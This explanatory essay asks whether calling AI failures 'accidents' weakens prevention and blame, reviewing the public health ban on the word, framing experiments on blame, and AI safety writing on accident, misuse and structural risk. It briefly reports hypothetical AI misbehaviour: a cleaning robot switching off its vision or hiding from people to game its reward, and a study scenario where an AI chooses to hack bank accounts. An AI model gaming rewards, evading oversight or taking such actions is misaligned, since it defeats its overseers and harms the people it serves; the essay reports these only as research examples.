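# Whether Calling AI Failures Accidents Distorts Prevention and Responsibility

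## Why public health stopped saying accident

In ordinary English an accident is a harmful event that nobody intended. For most of the twentieth century doctors and newspapers used the word for car crashes, house fires, falls and poisonings. From the 1970s onwards a growing number of public health writers objected to it. They argued that people who hear "accident" think of bad luck, and so do not look for causes that somebody could remove. The best-known product of their campaign is Davis and Pless's *BMJ bans "accidents"* (2001), an editorial in which two editors announced that the BMJ, a leading general medical journal, was banning the word.

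Writers on artificial intelligence now also use "accident" as one of their usual headings for risk, alongside deliberate misuse. Whether the public health objection applies to AI failures is an open question. An AI failure is a case in which an AI system behaves in a way its makers or users did not want. Examples include a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, a chatbot telling a patient the wrong dose, and an AI agent (software that uses an AI model to act on its own) deleting a customer's files while doing another job. A failure need not hurt anybody, so the chatbot has failed even if a pharmacist spots the wrong dose in time.

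Calling an AI failure an accident might affect what people do next. If engineers, regulators and newspaper readers all attribute a driverless car crash to bad luck, they have little reason to ask who tested the software or who decided it was ready for the road. But if the word doesn't change how people respond, arguing about it takes time they could spend working on the software.

### An old complaint

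*Accidents and acts of God* (Loimer and Guarnieri, 1996) traces both terms through statistics, law and religion. By their account, people interested in public health already knew in the 1600s that unintended injuries were neither random nor unexpected, and legal scholars of the 1800s saw that "accident" was useless for technical purposes. No Bible used the word before the mid-twentieth century, when it appeared in a paraphrase. Loimer and Guarnieri also dispute some writers' argument that everybody understands "accident" well enough without a perfect definition. They answer that people who lack a clear definition substitute an image, which may be distorted or harmful.

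Their claim about the 1600s is open to dispute. In *'Telling Pretty Stories'* (2017), a chapter on accounts of accidents in early modern England, Craig Spence finds that people commonly saw accidents either as direct acts of divine providence or as the outcome of unique circumstances that nobody could chart. Intellectuals of the time actively resisted the idea that accidents were repeatable events with earthly causes. John Graunt, who drew early population statistics from London's published lists of deaths, thought that sudden violent deaths allowed no analysis beyond counting. Graunt is about the likeliest candidate for a seventeenth-century person with an interest in public health, so the two accounts conflict directly. Injuries follow patterns whether or not people noticed them then, so the case against the word "accident" holds either way. But people probably did not already understand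 those patterns and then lose sight of them because of the word.

The complaint is at least as old as 1882. *Accidents*, an article from that year, traces the notion of accident to the ancients, who thought such events came from heaven, and argues that investigation will instead reveal ignorance, carelessness or design on somebody's part. In one example, a kerosene lamp bursts and sets fire to a person's clothing. The article assigns most of the fault to the careless or ignorant person who handled the lamp, and some to the man who supplied the oil, because he could have tested it in five minutes at no expense.

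The word also caused trouble in law. Britain's Workmen's Compensation Acts let injured workers claim compensation whether or not their employer had been negligent. Corfield (1913), in *What Is an Accident?*, told a medical audience that the Acts did not define "accident". Its meaning therefore varied from case to case. The earliest definition Corfield could find was a mishap neither expected nor designed.

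By the middle of the twentieth century, researchers had data against the idea that injuries happen by chance. Bonilla-Escobar and Gutiérrez (2014), in *Injuries are not accidents*, credit John Gordon with the first epidemiological analysis of injuries, in 1949. Gordon found that injuries vary by season, over the years, and between places and social classes, much as infectious diseases do. William Haddon, the physician whose matrix became the field's main analytic tool, stopped using "accident" in his later work. Langley (1988), in *The need to discontinue the use of the term "accident"*, argued that the word hindered prevention.

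### The ban

Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, made the case most clearly in *Medical accidents* (1993). He argued that "crash" describes what an observer saw, while "accident" also implies, without evidence, a general explanation that the event happened because of fate or luck.

Evans asks the reader to imagine a young man who quarrels with his wife about buying a sofa on a dark, rainy morning. He leaves late for work in a rage, drives a poorly maintained car too fast into a badly designed and poorly lit curve, skids, and dies in a crash with a truck driven by an older man. He would have lived if any one of a great many things had been different, including the bald tyres, the seat belt he did not wear, the policing of the speed limit, the rain, and the price of sofas. Evans saw little value in calling any one of these the cause, and avoided the word "cause" as well as "accident".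 It helps more to know which factors affect risk and by how much. On this view, "accident" and "driver error" are both bad terms because they cut the inquiry short.

Eight years later Evans's argument became editorial policy. Davis and Pless reasoned that readers often take an accident to be unpredictable and therefore unavoidable, whereas most injuries and the events that lead to them are predictable and preventable. They searched their own journal for January 1996 to December 2000 and found the word in the titles or abstracts of 101 articles, and somewhere in 1,559. They objected to titles that mentioned road traffic accidents, playground accidents, accidental overdoses and medical accidents.

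Editors could make exceptions to the ban at their discretion, and authors could keep the word when referring to specific terms in the international classification of diseases then in use. Davis and Pless also granted that earthquakes, lightning, avalanches and storms at sea may look like bad luck, but added that people can often predict where these will strike and stay away.

Good substitutes for "accident" were hard to find. For particular kinds of event, the editors suggested terms such as "motor vehicle crashes", "playground injuries" and "unintentional drug overdoses". Not all their substitutes were as neutral as "crash". They proposed replacing "medical accidents" with "medical errors", but Evans had pointed out that a patient may die after a procedure that everyone performed flawlessly by the standards of the day. "Error" assumes an explanation before there is evidence for it, which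 was the original objection to "accident".

Davis and Pless found no word for the whole class of events. They considered and rejected "mishaps", "misadventures", "calamities", "events" and "incidents", floated "injidents", and asked readers for suggestions. Bijur (1995) had anticipated this problem six years earlier in *What's in a name?*. The field had been replacing "accident" with "injury", but an injury is the damage to the body, whereas the accident was the event that caused it. Without the old word, researchers had no name for one event that injures several people, or for an event that could have injured someone but did not. Bijur suggested "injury producing event", or IPE, but Davis and Pless did not adopt it.

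Within two weeks, a flood of online responses had berated the BMJ for political correctness, according to a note in the journal, *Politically correct—or just plain kooky?* (2001). The note restated the reason for the ban, which was that most events that injure people follow a series of earlier events at which someone could intervene. By November 2002, the journal was putting its own "success" in quotation marks, in *Ban a word for Christmas and please an old journal*. Bruggen, in a letter titled *An accident?*, regretted how often a later editorial had used the word. Pless (2013), in *NYPD joins in banning the A word*, recalled that the ban met a storm of criticism and that many editors generally ignored it, but that it had one strong ally, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

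Some journals did adopt the policy. The *Canadian Medical Association Journal* agreed to follow the BMJ after a reader objected to "accident" in its coverage of a fatal school bus crash, according to an exchange between Shepherd and Sibbald. *Injury Prevention*, the specialist journal that Pless edited at the time of the ban, still tells authors not to use the word except in formal titles such as the Child Accident Prevention Trust.

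### Sorting by intent and mechanism

Davis and Pless referred authors who could no longer use the word "accident" to a CDC framework that classifies each injury by intent and by mechanism. Intent can be unintentional, self-inflicted, inflicted by another person, or undetermined. Mechanism is the external object, substance or activity that caused the injury, such as a motor vehicle, a fall, a fire, a firearm or a poison. A death by poisoning may therefore be classified as unintentional, a suicide, a homicide, or of undetermined intent.

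The CDC built the grid to standardise tables of injury data, but it is also a useful guide to wording because it separates intent from mechanism, which "accident" runs together. "Unintentional" means only that nobody meant the harm, so a statistician can enter a death under that heading without deciding whether anyone saw it coming, could have stopped it or deserves blame. People who work on prevention can use the mechanism column to decide where to look, since the measures that stop falls do little about carbon monoxide. The "undetermined" value is useful too, because coders who had to choose between "accident" and "crime" would sometimes have to guess.

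### Five claims in one word

A speaker who calls an event an accident may mean that it was unintended, unforeseen, unforeseeable, unavoidable or blameless. None of these claims guarantees the next, though people easily infer each from the one before. The kerosene lamp case of 1882, with some details changed, shows why each inference can fail.

Suppose the householder noticed the oil flare up the night before, suspected it was bad, and lit the lamp anyway because there was no other light in the house. The fire was unintended, but the householder had foreseen it. If the householder noticed nothing and gave the oil no thought, the fire was unforeseen but still foreseeable, since a five-minute test would have shown the danger. If no test known at the time could have identified the bad oil, nobody could have foreseen that this lamp would burst. The burn was still avoidable, because a lamp on a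 high bracket, away from anyone's sleeves, would have burst without burning anybody. Finally, even if no precaution would have helped, the supplier who did not bother to test the oil was careless. People may reasonably blame him for that, even if a court declined to make him pay for a burn that his test would not have prevented.

When public health writers call injuries foreseeable or predictable, they mean a kind of event rather than a single case. Pless quotes a 2010 road safety report on the 3,500 people who would die on the world's roads that day. Around 3,000 of them would live in developing countries, and at least half would be pedestrians or other vulnerable road users outside a car. Nobody could have named any of the victims in advance, so a bereaved family can be right to call a death unpredictable while an epidemiologist can also be right to call such deaths predictable.

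Most formal definitions include only the first two claims. Corfield's early source has "not expected or designed", and the Oxford dictionary entry that Bonilla-Escobar and Gutiérrez quote defines an accident as an incident that happens unexpectedly and unintentionally. SafetyLit, a database of injury research, defines the word as "unintentional, unplanned, unanticipated" when used in injury prevention, though it lists "act of God" among the general senses. Bonilla-Escobar and Gutiérrez argue that road injuries are not accidental because their causes are predictable and preventable. But under the definition they quote, a preventable event can be an accident if nobody expected or intended it. Their argument needs the remaining claims, which must come from what hearers add to the dictionary meaning.

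### The critique as an argument

Put as an argument, the public health critique has three premises:

1. "Accident" tells people more than that nobody intended the event. They also take it to have been unforeseeable, unavoidable, blameless, or some mixture of these.
2. As a result they expect less from prevention and hold fewer people responsible.
3. Another word would change that.

The critique also depends on most injuries being foreseeable and preventable, and epidemiologists had good evidence that they are. If injuries happened at random, "accident" would describe them well. Applying the critique to AI requires separate evidence that most AI failures are foreseeable and preventable too.

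Neither Evans nor Davis and Pless measured how the word "accident" affects people. They stated what it conveys and assumed readers would agree, although Girasek's *How members of the public interpret the word accident* (1999) had by the time of the ban reported a telephone survey of Americans on the question.

The campaigners' anecdotes are hard to interpret. Pless describes a truck driver who hit and killed a 30-year-old artist cycling in New York, left the scene and never faced charges. "There's no criminality," a police spokesman told a newspaper. "That's why they call it an accident." The spokesman gave the lack of criminality as the reason for using the word, whereas the critique requires the word to shape the judgement. The department later replaced "accident" with "collision" as part of a package of reforms. The reforms also sent investigators to crashes with critical injuries, when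 previously they had gone only if a victim had died or seemed likely to. If New York's investigations improved afterwards, the extra investigators are a more likely reason than the new word.

Critics of the word "accident" also had concerns about blame. Evans suspected that the word's strongest appeal is that it exonerates the people involved, but also warned that people move too easily from identifying risk factors to assigning blame. Davis and Pless acknowledged Girasek's concern that slogans such as "injuries aren't accidents" may lead people to blame victims and withdraw support from survivors. A new word would be a mixed success if it made people more willing to prevent injuries but also more likely to blame the injured.

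Prevention may not depend on changing the vocabulary. Bonilla-Escobar and Gutiérrez report the success of a community scheme in the Swedish town of Lidköping that was called the Lidköping Accident Prevention Programme. Injuries there fell by 2.4% a year among boys and 2.1% among girls. Bijur advised researchers not to bring "accident" back into their own work, but noted that the academic change had not affected public usage. Bijur thought that people who speak to the public would probably have to keep saying "accident" while stressing that accidents are predictable and preventable.

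## Whether the word changes how people judge blame and prevention

Most Americans take the word "accident" to mean something that someone could have prevented. That was the main result of Girasek's 1999 telephone survey of 943 adults from randomly chosen households. The interviewers explained that they meant falls, drownings, fires, burns and poisonings as well as car accidents. They then asked four yes-or-no questions about whether the word usually brought to mind an event that was preventable, predictable, controlled by fate, or done on purpose.

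Of the respondents, 83% thought of preventability and 26% thought of fate. The campaigners' guess about predictability was more accurate, since 71% thought of an event that nobody could have predicted. Only 4% thought of something done on purpose.

Of Girasek's respondents, 83% thought of accidents as preventable and 71% thought of them as unpredictable, so at least 54% must have thought both. Those respondents didn't conclude that accidents are unavoidable because they are unpredictable, as Davis and Pless had reasoned readers would.

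Girasek suggests they had single cases in mind, and most people who ignore safety advice do die of something other than an injury. But people can take precautions without knowing who will be hurt or when. Even fatalism may do less harm than it seems to. Girasek cites a study of a poor neighbourhood in Glasgow, where a minority of parents were fatalistic about children's injuries, mainly as a way of coping and less as a substitute for taking care.

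Like many telephone polls, the survey had a low response rate (35%), although the people who refused lived in areas whose age, income, education and racial mix closely matched those of participants. Fatalistic answers were more common among respondents under 40 and those without a college education. Both groups have a higher risk of injury, but a single survey can't show whether their beliefs contribute to that risk or result from it.

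A bigger limitation is that the interviewers asked people to think about the word, while Evans was worried about readers who don't. Someone who tells an interviewer that accidents are preventable might still read "accident" in a headline and move on without thinking about prevention. None of the four questions concerned blame, either, so the survey can't show whether the word leads people to hold anyone responsible.

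### Swapping one word for another

Testing whether the word "accident" itself has an effect requires asking some people about accidents and others about the same thing under a different name, which researchers have rarely done. *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word "Accident"?* (Girasek, 2023) reviewed eleven studies from seven countries, carried out between 1979 and 2012. In every study, a majority (56% to 89%) regarded the events as preventable even though the questions said "accident". Only two of the studies swapped "accident" for "injury", and this made no difference to how preventable people thought the events were.

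Girasek's 1999 article describes one such swap, in a telephone survey of 404 American parents. Most (87%) agreed that most accidents are preventable, and their answers did not depend on whether the question said "accident" or "injury". This is fairly weak evidence against the critique. If half the parents heard each word, a real difference of up to about seven percentage points could have been attributed to chance. With agreement already so high, a better word also could not have raised the figure much. Bijur had pointed out that "injury" is not a true substitute for "accident", so a campaigner could reasonably say that "crash" would have been a fairer test.

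*Public beliefs about the preventability of unintentional injury deaths* (Girasek, 2001), a later paper on the same 943 adults, reports their estimates of how many deaths are preventable. On average, they estimated that 56% of "fatal accidents" were preventable, compared with 53% of deaths from falls, 62% of deaths from motor vehicle crashes and from fires and burns, 67% of drownings and 70% of "accidental poisonings". The estimate for the general label was lower than most of the specific ones, which fits the critique. But the highest estimate was for a category with "accidental" in its name, so the kind of death probably matters more than the label.

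The critique's second premise also assumes that people who see an injury as preventable will want more done to prevent it. Girasek collected some reasons to doubt this. People seem less willing to pay for government programmes against deaths that the victims could have avoided themselves. The more preventable they think a hazard is, the more they tend to underestimate their own risk from it. They also think that hazards within a person's control should be regulated less strictly. Prevention advocates in Arizona reported that others often regard the parents of drowned children as "incompetent" and "uncaring". A campaign that persuaded everyone that drownings are preventable could therefore increase contempt for parents without getting more pools fenced.

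### Freak accidents in the newspapers

News stories can show what people use the word to do, which surveys can't. *'It was a freak accident'* (2012), by Smith, Girasek and colleagues, examined 250 stories about human injuries that used the phrase "freak accident" and appeared in the Associated Press, the *New York Times* or the *Philadelphia Inquirer* between 2005 and 2009. Of the 220 stories about a specific event, 84% contained nothing about prevention, and only 8% had a clear prevention message. Stories were less likely to mention prevention when the journalist chose the phrase than when somebody else said it.

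Most of the injured were professional athletes. One basketball player cut up an apple, forgot he had left the knife on his bed, and needed ten stitches after rolling onto it. He could have avoided the injury simply by putting the knife away.

Several of the people quoted had something to gain from calling an event a "freak accident". A baseball player used the phrase after changing his account of how he had hurt his eye. After a fatal minibus crash, the director of the organisation that ran the group home involved spoke of "one of those terrible, sad freak accidents". Smith and colleagues found that speakers could use the phrase to deflect responsibility or deny intent, and point out that the long debate about "accident" had paid little attention to responsibility.

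This research establishes that people with something to lose use the phrase "freak accident", but not that the phrase works, because the study did not measure its effect on readers. It also had no comparison group of injury stories without the phrase. Earlier research had found that injury coverage in general misses chances to promote safety, so the 84% may reflect newspapers' habits more than the phrase itself. "Freak" also adds a claim of rarity that "accident" lacks.

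People may also choose their words to fit a judgement they have already made. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* reports an experiment in which participants watched an event, described it in their own words and decided how much the person involved should pay for the damage. Those who thought the person had acted intentionally were more likely to use agentive wording, meaning sentences that name who did what, and participants who used such wording tended to demand more money. An association between wording and judgement therefore doesn't by itself show which influenced the other.

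### Naming the person who did it

The best evidence that wording can change judgements comes from experiments that assign the wording at random. The most influential is Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), *How much for a transitive?*, which tested the effect of grammar rather than the word "accident". In it, 236 Stanford students read about a Mrs Smith, who starts a fire as she gets up from a restaurant table. In the agentive version, "she toppled the candle" and ignited the tablecloth. In the other, "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth ignited. Both versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives.

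The students then rated Mrs Smith's blame on a scale from 1 to 7 and decided how much of the restaurant's $1,500 loss she should pay. Agentive wording raised the average blame rating from 4.01 to 4.83 and the average payment from $689 to $935, a reported difference of $247, or 36%.

In a second study, 179 other students also learned how much blame an independent panel had assigned to Mrs Smith. Even with this better guide to blame, agentive wording added $153 to the payment. The panel's verdict had a much larger effect. The average payment was $426 when the panel found her barely to blame and $974 when it found her almost wholly to blame.

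The two versions may suggest different facts. "She toppled the candle" implies that her hand knocked it over, whereas "the candle toppled" leaves room for an unsteady table. A reader who blames her more after the first sentence may have drawn a sensible inference. Fausey and Boroditsky partly answered this objection with a third study, in which 589 people read about and judged the 2004 Super Bowl performance where Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Some also watched the video. Overall, participants assigned Timberlake 39% of the blame after agentive wording ("tore part of the bodice") and 30% after non-agentive wording ("part of the bodice tore"). The effect was about the same among people who had seen the video.

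The third study also let people attribute the event to chance. They assigned 34% to chance after agentive wording and 43% after non-agentive wording. Of all the results in these experiments, this comes closest to what Evans feared, that a way of describing harm makes people attribute it to luck. But none of the texts contained the word "accident". The sentence structure had the effect by itself, so a newspaper that banned the word could still produce the effect by printing "the candle toppled".

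The effect has held up fairly well in English and less well in Croatian. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant studies with American adults and with Croatian students. They reproduced the original results in English. In Croatian, agentive wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. Posavec (2023), in *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, a master's thesis at the University of Zagreb, tested 13 different stories with 462 young Croatian speakers. Agentive wording increased blame in four of the stories and did not affect punishment in any.

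The differences between languages might come from habit. English speakers commonly say "she broke the vase" even when she didn't mean to, while Spanish and Japanese speakers more often use a form closer to "the vase broke". Posavec describes a police interview in which a Spanish-speaking suspect said he had dropped somebody while carrying them on the stairs, using a form that marks an act as unintended. The interpreter translated this into ordinary agentive English, and the officer took it as an admission of guilt. The translation left out that the act was unintended. Nearly all of Girasek's respondents understood "accident" to imply this, so using the word would have made the record more accurate.

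### Crash reports

Two experiments come closer to the public health campaign because they replace "accident", though they also change much else. *Research*, a summary from Rutgers University (Hannigan, 2021), describes the earlier one, which Tara Goddard, Kelcie Ralph and colleagues published in 2019. American participants read one of three versions of a news story about a driver hitting a pedestrian. Readers of the standard version tended to blame the pedestrian, but they were much less likely to do so if the story said "crash" and made the driver the subject of its sentences. A third version added crash statistics and a description of the road. Its readers shifted blame towards the road and were more likely to support lower speed limits and changes to the street.

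Von Schneidemesser and Caviola, in *Language Matters* (2025), repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people. Their first version imitated ordinary German reporting, with the headline "Accident: Pedestrian hit by car – dead". The second began "Collision: Driver hits pedestrian – dead" and referred to the driver throughout. The third kept this wording and added that drivers often broke the speed limit on that street, that it had no crossing at that point, and that drivers in the city had already killed five pedestrians that year.

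| | Usual wording | Driver-focused wording | Driver-focused wording with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility assigned to the driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Responsibility assigned to the pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Responsibility assigned to other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Readers who wanted no penalty | 22.2% | 18.1% | 11.5% |
| Readers who would revoke the driver's licence | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
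| Support for more police checks | 65.4% | 67.7% | 70.9% |
| Support for a safer street design | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |
| Support for a campaign teaching pedestrians to cross safely | 52.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% |

The new wording moved about four and a half points of responsibility from the pedestrian to the driver. Adding context moved a further 11 points away from the pedestrian, some to the driver and some to other factors. The other factors that readers named also changed. About 65% of those named after the usual article concerned the weather or surroundings, such as darkness, compared with 26% after the article with context. Readers of the article with context more often named things like missing traffic lights.

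Von Schneidemesser and Caviola conclude that context increased support for structural measures, but the increase for a safer street design was not statistically significant. The increase in support for police checks and the fall in support for the pedestrian campaign were both significant. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a fuller report changes whom people blame, but weaker evidence that it changes their support for safer street design.

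Neither crash experiment shows how much of the effect came from the noun. The second German article replaced "accident" with "collision", but it also replaced the car with a driver as the one acting, made passive verbs active and dropped a reflexive phrase that made the pedestrian sound responsible for his own injuries. Fausey and Boroditsky's results suggest that grammar alone could account for the whole change. The third article also changed the facts, so readers who shifted blame after reading it were responding to evidence. In the first two articles, the pedestrian was in the road "for as yet unknown reasons" and the driver had "overlooked" him. The third article had him crossing between a bus stop and a pharmacy, and it omitted the excuse for the driver.

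Both of the revised German articles still used the word *Unfallstelle*, or accident site, for the place where the man received first aid. According to the published translation, the question about responsibility also used the word "accident" in all three groups. To isolate the word's effect, a researcher would need to compare two versions of the same article that differ only in whether they use "accident" or "collision".

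### Wording in reports of AI failures

People who write about AI argue over words much as the campaigners did. The usual term for a chatbot stating something false as if it were true is "hallucination". *Confabulation* (2024) makes the case for "confabulation" instead, a term also borrowed from psychiatry. It argues that this word avoids suggesting that a language model has sensory experiences, is kinder to people with mental illness, and makes it clearer that there was no malicious intent. These arguments about connotation could be right, but like the BMJ's editorial, they don't include any measurement of how people respond to the words.

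The more common worry is about human-like descriptions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, warns that people who treat an AI system as an independent actor may blame the system and forget the humans behind it. Talk of a self-driving car's "poor judgment", for example, might protect the company that built the car from blame. Critics of the word "accident" have a different complaint, that it removes blame altogether. The review adds that researchers still need controlled and long-term studies to establish what human-like descriptions do.

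A few controlled studies exist. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), a team at the University of South Carolina had students read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose dangerous home cure for a cold hospitalized several people and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I., and the text presented the system as something the company had built. The 122 students included in the analysis rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were on a scale up to 100.

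On average the wording made almost no difference. The AI's responsibility averaged 49.9 when the text presented it as the doer and 49.1 when the text presented it as a tool. The company's averages were 72.1 and 69.3, so if anything people held the company more responsible when the AI was the doer, whereas the worry is that they would hold it less responsible. Effects appeared only in statistical models that accounted for each student's reported experience of AI. In those models, students with little experience assigned more responsibility to the AI when the text presented it as the doer, and students with more experience did not. The team argues that familiarity with AI makes people less susceptible to the wording. That is plausible, but the study was too small to settle much, because with groups of 57 and 65 and answers scattered across the whole scale, even a gap of 12 points between the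 averages could have been chance.

The other experiments found less of an effect. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* describes one in which an adviser gave a user wrong medical advice that cost the user money. Participants read about a human adviser, an AI adviser described in humanised language, or an AI adviser described in mechanical language. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI affected how they assigned responsibility, but the language used to describe the AI had no significant effect.

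Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran the largest of these tests, with 815 Americans. Participants read seven or eight pages of news and explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or plain wording. For example, the plain wording replaced a reference to how models "think and make the decisions they do" with "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also answered questions about loss of human control and whether safety testing works.

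The human-like wording had little or no effect on any of these opinions. The result carries some weight because Hou and colleagues did shift a fifth group's views with one session of reading articles that warned about the dangers of AI. Years of reading human-like wording might still have an effect. The experiment also varied the background reading rather than the description of the failure, so it doesn't directly test how a newspaper should report a chatbot's mistake.

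What happened seems to affect blame much more than how a writer describes it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, and varied who had decided to do it. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the AI's blame at 47 out of 100 and the user's at 87. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, the ratings were 74 for the AI and 50 for the user. The AI's blame changed by 26 points, compared with less than one point between the two wordings in the Dr. A.I. study. The stories differ, so the comparison is rough, but a journalist who wants readers to blame the right party would do better to find out who gave the instruction than to focus on the choice of verb.

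Blame that people first place on a machine can also shift to a person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for unintended harms, including a data loss and a harmful weight-loss plan. About 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Jurors moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the person using the system in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on the method of calculation. If human-like wording increases the blame people place on AI, injured people might end up bearing part of it. The experiment did not vary the wording, so it can't show whether this would happen.

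None of these AI experiments compares readers who see a failure called an "accident" with readers who see the same failure called something else. None tests "hallucination" or "glitch" this way either. The critique's third premise, that a different word would change people's judgements, therefore remains untested for AI.

A suitable test would be easy to design. Each reader would see one of four reports of a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose. The reports would state the same facts but differ in whether they use "accident" or "failure" and whether they name the company that released the chatbot. Readers would then say who was responsible and which precautions they would support. The main difficulty would be recruiting enough readers. In the German experiment, changing the noun and the grammar together shifted ratings of the driver's responsibility by about a fifth of a standard deviation,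 a small effect. If the noun accounts for half of that, a researcher would need roughly 3,100 people for a good chance of detecting it.

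## Accident, misuse and structural risk in writing on AI safety

AI safety researchers have used "accident" as a technical term for a decade and have argued among themselves about it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential early paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. It also describes an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results".

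This definition includes two of the five claims that a speaker might make by calling a harm an accident, namely that it was unintended and that it was unforeseen. It doesn't imply that the harm was unavoidable or that nobody was to blame. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since the causes that Amodei and colleagues list include giving the system the wrong objective and being careless about how it learns.

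Their running example is a robot that cleans offices. It might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it. If its designers reward it for finding no mess, it might switch off its own vision, or hide from people so that they can't tell it about new messes. Even when the designers know what they want, they can't check every decision, so the robot may throw out somebody's phone along with the sweet wrappers. It may also try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or use habits that were safe in an office on a factory floor, where they may be dangerous.

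A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise the robot for breaking it, but nobody can list everything in an office that a robot shouldn't break. So any one of these accidents might surprise the designer, even though Amodei and colleagues could describe the kinds of accident in advance. Epidemiologists make the same distinction when they call road deaths predictable even though they can't say who will die.

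*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions misuse only briefly, as "abuse", in a list of related problems such as privacy and fairness. Its example is a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system to break into a website. OpenAI's *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, a post announcing the paper, explained that preventing accidents means ensuring that AI systems "do what people actually want them to do". On that reading, almost any AI failure that nobody wanted is an accident.

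Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where in the process things went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) interprets "the process" as the technical design process, and compares three of the original problems with real cases to find what such a framework leaves out. Other writers had already suggested, in general terms, that it leaves out the setting in which engineers work.

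### Adding structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote that AI risks were usually divided into misuse and accidents. They thought this division missed a great deal because both categories look at the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. They proposed adding a structural perspective to examine how AI changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect the way people build and use AI.

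Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railway as a historical example. On one account of the First World War, which historians still debate, Europe's railways contributed to the war because their interlocking schedules forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI could similarly weaken nuclear deterrence by helping one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, which would give the second state a reason to escalate early in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

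Incentives can also contribute to an event that looks like an ordinary accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

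In public health, Evans and the BMJ's editors feared that the word "accident" stops people from looking for causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead think that people who adopt the accident perspective find a cause, an engineer who lacked patience, competence or caution, and then stop looking too soon.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues for treating structural risk as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a third category alongside accidents and misuse. The Uber crash had structural causes, but it can also count as an accident because the engineers showed some incompetence. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

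One reader of the post objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, because the engineers must have realised that their decision would probably make the cars less safe. The discussion that followed produced a scale borrowed from law: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance that somebody should have known about) and accident (a chance that nobody could have been expected to know about). AI safety writers disagree about whether "accident" covers only the last step of this scale or everything after intent.

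### The case for the word

*Proposal*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, urges people to call the danger from unaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) an accident risk, in the sense of an industrial accident. People outside the field who hear that AI might kill everyone often assume somebody will use it as a weapon. In the post's imagined conversation, a listener who hears "accident" thinks at once of car crashes and asks whether more laboratory testing would help.

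The post also argues that society handles heavy machinery better than it handles AI. A factory can't satisfy its inspectors with good intentions, or even with one expert's brilliant safety plan. *Proposal* therefore predicts that the word "accident" will make people demand more precautions, whereas Davis and Pless predicted fewer. Both predictions could be right for different audiences, if engineers associate the word with inspections and newspaper readers associate it with bad luck.

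Steven Byrnes uses the word in much the same way in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series on the safety of future AI modelled on the brain. The series warns of accidents with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and act across as wide a range of tasks as people can. Byrnes compares these accidents to Chernobyl, where nobody at the plant wanted a runaway chain reaction. Engineers already knew how to control one, and the disaster happened because people did not follow best practice. An accident in this sense can be foreseeable, avoidable and somebody's fault.

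### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, an AI researcher whom Amodei and colleagues thanked for comments on the 2016 paper, thinks this usage does harm. His *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) is about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

Krueger argues that "accident" suggests an effect nobody could have predicted, while the danger from AI is painfully obvious. Developers who release it recklessly should know better, and some of them almost certainly do. Failing to predict the particular way it goes wrong is no excuse, and neither are good intentions. Krueger concludes that calling the result an accident absolves people who deserve blame.

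"Misuse" doesn't fit either, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, though most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Krueger therefore thinks that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. The post recommends *Clarifications* as a primer, even though *Clarifications* warns against stating how much of the risk is structural. Krueger's claim is easier to defend if it means that incentives are an important cause of most of the risk.

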